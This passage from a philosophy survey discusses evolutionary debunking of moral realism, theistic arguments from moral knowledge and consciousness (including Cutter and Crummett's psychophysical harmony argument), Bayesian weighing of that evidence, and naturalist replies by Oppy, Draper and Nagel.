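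Realists can accept the second answer and say that it is bad for anyone to have a sensation they strongly dislike, even if everybody believes otherwise. Street counts dislike as an evaluative attitude, so this may not be realism by her definition. But it preserves the claim most realists care about, that believing cruelty is harmless does not make it harmless.

### Explanations that use a third factor

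Two things can vary together because both are connected to something else. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, uses this idea to explain how our beliefs could match moral truths that neither cause them nor depend on them. His explanation has four steps:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured creatures whose beliefs about what is good led them to do things that helped them survive.
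3. So people tend to believe that such things are good.
4. Because survival is good, such things usually are good to some extent.

Survival is the third factor. It explains why we have the beliefs, and because survival is good, many of them are true. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, Leibniz's phrase for the relation between mind and body, but doesn't suppose that God arranged it. People who start with some true beliefs can correct the rest by reflection.

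Wielenberg's third factor is the mental abilities, such as reasoning, that he thinks give any creature rights. A creature also needs these abilities to think about rights, so anyone who believes they have rights is correct. Evolution explains how we came to have the abilities, and a basic moral truth connects them with rights.

Neither explanation covers very much. Slave owners had the abilities Wielenberg describes and correctly believed that they themselves had rights, but they were still wrong about their slaves. Enoch's explanation works for the belief that food and shelter are good. It works less well for beliefs about how to treat other people's children, because a male lion can have more descendants by killing other males' cubs. If humans had evolved to behave that way, survival would still have been good, but many of their moral beliefs would have been terrible. So it is still partly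 luck that we evolved to cooperate. Wielenberg suggests that the laws of nature may be necessary, in which case evolution could not have turned out differently. Relying on this is a serious drawback, since few philosophers think the laws are necessary.

### Whether they assume what they should explain

Both explanations begin with a moral claim. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Wielenberg assumes that certain abilities give their owner rights. Evolution would have led us to find both claims attractive even if they were false. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* makes this objection to Wielenberg's appeal to "wide agreement" about rights. It cites George Santayana, who dismissed such agreement as an "inevitable and hygienic bias" when Bertrand Russell appealed to it in ethics.

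Creatures with very different values could give the same kind of explanation. Street imagines people who evolved more like social insects and care about their own survival only when it is useful to the community. They could say that serving the community is the only thing good in itself, that selection made them believe so, and that their beliefs are therefore reliable. If we disagree with them, at least one explanation starts from a false premise, and we can't tell which from the explanations alone.

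A realist can answer that we have to rely on some moral beliefs to check whether our moral beliefs are reliable, just as the scientific account of vision relies on observation. Dogramaci (2022) argues that evolution can explain our moral reliability as well as it explains our perceptual reliability, at least as far as philosophy can show. If we may not rely on any moral belief, we also cannot say that selection has led us away from the moral truth. Street thinks a match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts would be very unlikely because there are so many possible sets of values. But there are also countless possible worlds in which our senses deceive us, and we don't conclude that they probably do.

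This answer is enough to block the inference from evolution to complete moral scepticism, but it does not make moral belief as well supported as vision. The account of vision could have shown that vision is unreliable, and in places it has, since scientists have found illusions by measuring what people misperceive. It also refers to the predator when explaining why seeing one helped. Enoch's account explains why valuing survival helped without assuming that survival is good, and adds that assumption only to conclude that the belief is true. A realist who is already confident that survival is good can use Enoch's account to show that evolution is no reason to give up that confidence, but the account gives someone who was unsure no reason to become confident.

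### Whether God would have made us roughly right

Some theists accept Street's criticism of unguided evolution and draw a conclusion that she does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states their argument as follows, with small changes of wording:

1. Human beings know some objective moral truths.
2. If there were no God, they probably would not.
3. So there probably is a God.

Richard Swinburne supports the second premise by pointing out that many animals help one another without moral beliefs. Selection could therefore have produced helpful creatures that knew nothing of right and wrong. But God would have a reason to want creatures with moral knowledge, because they could freely choose good over evil and develop a relationship with God. Swinburne thinks this adds only a little to the case for theism. Mark Linville argues in more detail that naturalists cannot explain why our evolved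 moral beliefs should be trustworthy. Angus Ritchie argues that naturalists who treat morality as an expression of our attitudes can explain our moral judgements but not their authority, while those who treat it as objective cannot explain how we came to know about it.

The argument doesn't require God to interfere with evolution. When biologists call mutations random, they mean that mutations do not occur in response to what an organism needs, and such mutations can still have causes. God could have chosen laws and initial conditions that would produce creatures with roughly true moral beliefs. This would remove the luck that Enoch leaves unexplained, because God could have made sure that we did not evolve to think like lions.

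But people have made terrible moral mistakes, some of which lasted for thousands of years. Many societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. Curry and colleagues also had the impression that societies rank their shared values differently. In some, people felt bound to take revenge, while in others keeping the peace within the group mattered more. The theist can reply that God wanted us to be only roughly right and to learn the rest together, or that people often ignore what they know when it is in their interest. The second reply fits many slave owners, but it fits an inherited bias against outsiders much less well, because nobody chose to have that bias. And if God wanted people to choose freely between good and evil, it is puzzling that so many could not tell them apart.

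Street's explanation predicts this bias. Theism is compatible with the bias, since God may have had reasons for using natural selection despite its side effects, but theism gives us no reason to expect it. The more error a theist allows in calling our moral beliefs "roughly right", the less our moral knowledge counts as evidence of God.

The theistic argument also assumes that it is good for creatures to know right from wrong, because we have to rely on our own values to say what a perfectly good God would want. If evolution gives us reason to doubt our values, it gives us reason to doubt this one too. A theist who makes this assumption cannot fairly object when Enoch assumes that survival is good. The theist could avoid the assumption by defining God as a being who wants our moral beliefs to be true, whether or not that is good, but doing so builds what the argument was supposed to explain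 into the definition of God.

Adams can say that God knows what is obligatory by knowing what God has commanded. But Swinburne thinks the most basic moral truths are necessary, so for him God's moral knowledge is as hard to explain as God's knowledge of numbers.

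## Whether the arguments together favour theism over naturalism

Swinburne thinks that moral knowledge adds only a little to the case for God, and Layman makes a similarly modest claim for his own argument. But several arguments that each add a little might together make God's existence likely.

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga assembled one of the longest lists of such arguments. His *Two Dozen (or so) Theistic Arguments* (2007) consists of notes for a 1986 lecture, and he describes the arguments as sketches that still need work. In *Two dozen (or so) arguments for God* (2018), other philosophers develop each of them. Plantinga doesn't think belief in God needs arguments, but he thinks they can show that theism is a respectable option, bring out connections among a theist's beliefs, and calm doubts. For example, when he wakes at night doubting that God exists, he remembers that in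 his view there would be no right and wrong without God.

Most of these uses are for people who already believe. Plantinga also discusses Peter van Inwagen's harder test, under which a successful argument would convert ideal agnostics even if an ideal opponent could criticise it. Plantinga doubts that this test gives a single result, since agnostics differ in what else they believe.

### Adding up the evidence

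Swinburne asks how far each piece of evidence raises the probability that God exists. Internet Infidels' *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis* explains that he does not think any one of his arguments makes God's existence more probable than not. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *The Existence of God*, he first argues that all his arguments except the one from religious experience together bring the probability to at least one half, and then adds religious experience. He also holds, more controversially, that the evil in the world does not lower the probability.

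The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if theism is true divided by its probability if naturalism is true. To take account of the evidence, you multiply your earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose you start by thinking theism is a tenth as likely as naturalism, and that experience, intentionality, abstract objects and objective moral values are each twice as likely if theism is true. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 10 by 2 four times gives odds of 16 to 10 in favour of theism.

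These figures are invented, and so are those in the table, which treats theism and one form of naturalism as the only possibilities.

| Situation | Four ratios | New odds | Probability of theism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items are independent | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 to 10 | 62% |
| The items overlap | 2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 3.5 to 10 | 26% |
| The rival is liberal naturalism | 1.5, 1.2, 1, 1 | 1.8 to 10 | 15% |

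Pieces of evidence overlap when learning one makes the next less surprising. If you have already concluded that experience is not physical, you will be less surprised that thoughts are not physical either, so the second fact adds less evidence than it would alone. Plantinga's list includes separate arguments from propositions, numbers, sets and properties, but anyone who agrees with Field that there are no abstract objects will reject all of them for that one reason.

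A liberal naturalist who already believes in abstract objects and basic moral truths expects to find them as much as a theist does, which is why two of the ratios in the last row are 1. But a theory that assumes more is less likely to be true before we consider the evidence. If this kind of liberal naturalism started out only twice as likely as theism, the same evidence would bring the odds to 1.8 to 2, which is almost even. So liberal naturalists can't escape evidence against their view just by adding whatever they need to their list of basic things, and theists can't escape evidence against theirs by supposing that God wanted exactly the world we find.

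### From experience to God

Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, find the same basic argument in Robert Adams, Swinburne and J. P. Moreland. With small changes of wording, it runs:

1. Experiences are not physical, but particular kinds of experience regularly accompany particular brain states.
2. These regularities probably have an explanation.
3. The explanation is either scientific, citing laws of nature, or personal, citing what somebody intended.
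4. It is not scientific.
5. So it is probably personal, and God is the best candidate.

Scriptorium Daily's *The Argument from Consciousness* gives one reason for the fourth step: physical laws only rearrange particles, and no rearrangement seems to amount to a mind.

Adams (1987), in *Flavors, Colors, and God*, offers a more precise reason. If one pattern of electrical activity in the brain makes people see red and another makes them see yellow, a law that explained this would have to be more general than those two facts. It might assign a number to each pattern and each experience, and say that a pattern causes the experience with the same number. This could work for musical pitches, which have a natural order. But the taste of anise, the colour blue and the smell of hydrogen sulphide have no natural order. Without one, Adams argues, the law would merely list the pairings it was supposed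 to explain.

Medieval followers of Aristotle explained the experience of seeing a red apple by saying that redness spread from the apple through the air and the eye to the mind, much as heat spreads from a hot stone to water. Galileo and Descartes gave up this theory because they wanted a mathematical physics, and Descartes then held that God had chosen which sensation goes with which motion in the brain. Adams suspects that scientists felt able to separate physical qualities from experiences only because they took God's existence for granted.

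David Lewis, whose objection Adams discusses in *Qualia* (1995), held that the look of red is a physical property, so there is no correlation between the two to explain. Adams had already answered in his original essay that one can still ask why this property seems to people the way it does. Papineau would deny that the question makes sense. A liberal naturalist can accept the question and treat the correlations between physical states and experiences as basic laws, as Chalmers's naturalistic dualism does, although on Adams's view this would require a great many laws.

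Cutter and Crummett point out a gap in the argument. A long list of unconnected laws is improbable if there is no God, but any particular list is just as improbable if there is one, unless God has a reason to prefer it. It is hard to see why God would prefer anise to taste one way rather than another, so Cutter and Crummett look for a feature of the laws that a good God would value.

### Why pain goes with avoidance

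People avoid what hurts and pursue what feels good. We can conceive of different laws linking brain states to experiences, under which people would feel pleasure as they flinched from a flame and pain as they hugged their children. Other conceivable laws would make everyone hear the same buzzing noise all the time. Cutter and Crummett argue that most conceivable laws would produce a mismatch between experience and behaviour, so the match we find is extremely lucky if nobody designed it. God would have a reason to want the match, because it allows creatures to respond sensibly to what they feel. Pautz had already raised the match as a problem for dualists, but he rejects God as the solution.

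Natural selection explains why injuries cause a brain state that makes animals withdraw, but it does not so easily explain why that state hurts. As Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* notes, creatures whose feelings were reversed but who ate and reproduced as we do would pass on their genes just as well. William James answered, according to *The social origins of consciousness*, that pains and pleasures must have effects, because otherwise selection could not have matched them so well with harm and benefit.

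Cutter and Crummett raise a problem for the suggestion that pain's effects are enough to explain its fit with injury. They imagine a machine that prints "HIGH" when it makes a high noise and "LOUD" when it makes a loud one. Even if the noises influence the printing, that alone doesn't explain why the words match the noises, because the noises could have influenced the printing in countless other ways. Similarly, pleasure might have made muscles withdraw instead of pain.

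Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that if pain has any effects at all, it must make people try to get rid of it. Cutter and Crummett admit that it is hard to conceive of pain having very different mental effects, but they can conceive of it having the wrong physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Their admission seems to concede a lot, because if pain necessarily makes animals try to escape, and trying has some regular effect on their nerves, selection could favour animals whose nerves turned that effect into a useful movement. The regular effect would still need explaining, but much less would depend on luck. Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, instead explains the match by associative learning. This account is compatible with physicalism and some forms of dualism but not with epiphenomenalism.

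In *Consciousness, Harmony, Anthropic Reasoning*, Gómez-Torrente defends a reply based on what observers could find, since creatures whose experience was complete chaos might be unable to notice anything. Cutter and Crummett grant that such creatures might not count as observers, but argue that creatures with reversed pains and pleasures still would.

### The physicalist reply

Cutter and Crummett agree that if pain is identical to the state that makes people withdraw, the identity would explain, without appeal to luck, why pain and withdrawal go together. But physicalism implies only that pain is some physical state or other. They argue that before looking at the evidence, a physicalist had no more reason to expect pain to be a state that causes withdrawal than one that causes pursuit. They compare the physicalist to a visitor who is fairly sure that nobody could move the boulders on an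 island, and then finds them arranged like Stonehenge. The visitor should conclude that somebody did move them.

Many physicalists will deny that pain could have been something people pursue. Farkas argues that the unpleasantness of pain suits its role, and some functionalists think this role is part of what "pain" means. *The value of consciousness* proposes that a signal in the body feels like something only because other systems use it to control behaviour. Cutter and Crummett object that a mind with no body could have exactly the same experience as someone being tortured, which would be just as bad. A physicalist can doubt that such a mind is possible, and the dispute then becomes much like the one about zombies.

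They also grant that if pain is identical to a physical state, God could not have made it a different one. The match therefore supports theism only if God could choose the laws, which requires dualism or something like it. In their illustration, which uses figures they call artificial, the match is 50 times as likely on theism as on atheism, which turns odds of 1 to 10 for theism into 5 to 1. But suppose you think there is only a 10 percent chance that God, if he exists, could choose the laws, and that otherwise the match is just as likely on theism as on atheism. Then the match is only 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 times as likely on theism, and the odds become 5.9 to 10.

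Békefi (2025), in *Bernáth's Theistic Arguments*, treats the argument as a comparison of the advantages and disadvantages of rival theories, and argues that it does not depend on any view about free will. Safizadeh and Mohammadi-Rezaei (2025), in *The Psychophysical Harmony Argument*, try to raise its conclusion from probability to certainty. That would require ruling out every alternative to design, whereas Cutter and Crummett accept that other views on which the universe tends towards value may explain the match equally well. Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, asks why there is any experience for the laws linking physical states to experiences to arrange, since those physical states might never have occurred. He finds that several proposed solutions to the earlier puzzle face new difficulties here.

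### Whether evolution undermines naturalism

Plantinga has another argument, which does not depend on how experiences feel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is low, or nobody can say what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to doubt all their beliefs.
3. Those beliefs include naturalism itself.
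4. So nobody who sees this can rationally accept naturalism together with evolution.

Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and Plantinga argues that false beliefs can produce it. He imagines a prehistoric man who wants a tiger to eat him but always believes that the tiger in front of him won't, so he runs off to look for one that will. If brain states cause behaviour through their physical properties, what those states are about may not matter to survival.

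The main reply is that what a belief is about depends partly on what it does. On Papineau's and Millikan's theories, a belief's content is, roughly, the condition that makes the actions based on it succeed. If that is right, successful creatures could not be wrong about most everyday matters. A strange desire can make one false belief useful, but even without such a theory, it would be a remarkable accident if false beliefs kept guiding someone safely through new situations. This reply works better for beliefs about tigers than for beliefs about metaphysics, which our ancestors did not need. Naturalists can say that people extended their reliable everyday reasoning into science and checked the results by experiment. But experiments give less support to naturalism itself, and modest doubts about it would be reasonable. Theists should have similar doubts about their own metaphysics.

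### Simplicity and the more specific facts

Graham Oppy argues that naturalism has an advantage before anyone looks at particular evidence. Theists and naturalists agree that there is a natural world, and theists add God. Adding God is worthwhile only if it explains something better, and Oppy thinks it never does. If explanations must end with a brute fact or something that exists necessarily, they could end with the first state of the universe just as well as with God.

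Swinburne answers that God is a very simple thing to suppose, a single mind with unlimited power and knowledge. This disagreement affects the starting odds. If those were 1 to 1,000, the four ratios of 2 would raise them only to 16 to 1,000. Oppy's claim that theism never explains more is harder to defend. If the laws linking brains with experience really could have been otherwise, a good God would have had a reason to choose ones that match pain with avoidance, whereas the first state of the universe could not have had reasons.

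Paul Draper makes a different objection, that theists often describe their evidence too generally. Consciousness may be twice as likely on theism as on naturalism. But human consciousness depends heavily on the brain, so alcohol, a blow to the head or dementia can alter or remove it. Given that there is consciousness, this dependence may be twice as likely on naturalism, since God could have made minds that did not need brains. If so, the two facts together favour neither view. Swinburne thinks God would want creatures with bodies because bodies let them act and learn, but that doesn't explain why a disease can destroy someone's character.

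Naturalism Next's *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) uses Draper's objection against Cutter and Crummett. Draper had argued that pain and pleasure are distributed much as one would expect if they served survival and reproduction and nobody cared about creatures' welfare. Pain usually makes people avoid harm, but it also torments people with incurable diseases who can do nothing about them. Cutter and Crummett reply that the match between experience and behaviour may be strong enough evidence to outweigh suffering. They add that anyone who disagrees could consider Draper's "aesthetic deism", on which the creator cares about beauty but not about anyone's welfare, and so is not the God of theism.

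### Nagel's alternative

In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts much of the case against physicalism without becoming a theist. He argues that if physics cannot explain consciousness, a purely physical account of evolution is incomplete, because evolution produced conscious animals. He raises the same difficulty about reasoning and objective value. He thinks theism does not explain the natural order in its own terms, because it appeals to the intentions of a being outside that order.

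Nagel suggests instead that laws of nature may favour the development of life, minds and the recognition of value, without anyone having intended these results. This is a form of liberal naturalism. Another is panpsychism, which holds that the basic parts of matter have some kind of experience. In *Should panpsychists be supernaturalists?*, Buckareff (2023) argues against Joanna Leidenhag that panpsychists need not become theists.

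Cutter and Crummett deny that Nagel's view is naturalism in the ordinary sense, since it makes the universe tend towards what is valuable, but they do not try to show that theism is better. The main weakness of Nagel's view is that he does not state a law describing this tendency, so biologists have nothing to test. A theist can at least say why the universe would tend towards minds, because a good God would want minds to exist. But theists have not explained how God's wanting a brain state to hurt makes it hurt, and that link is no easier to understand than the one between the brain state and the pain.
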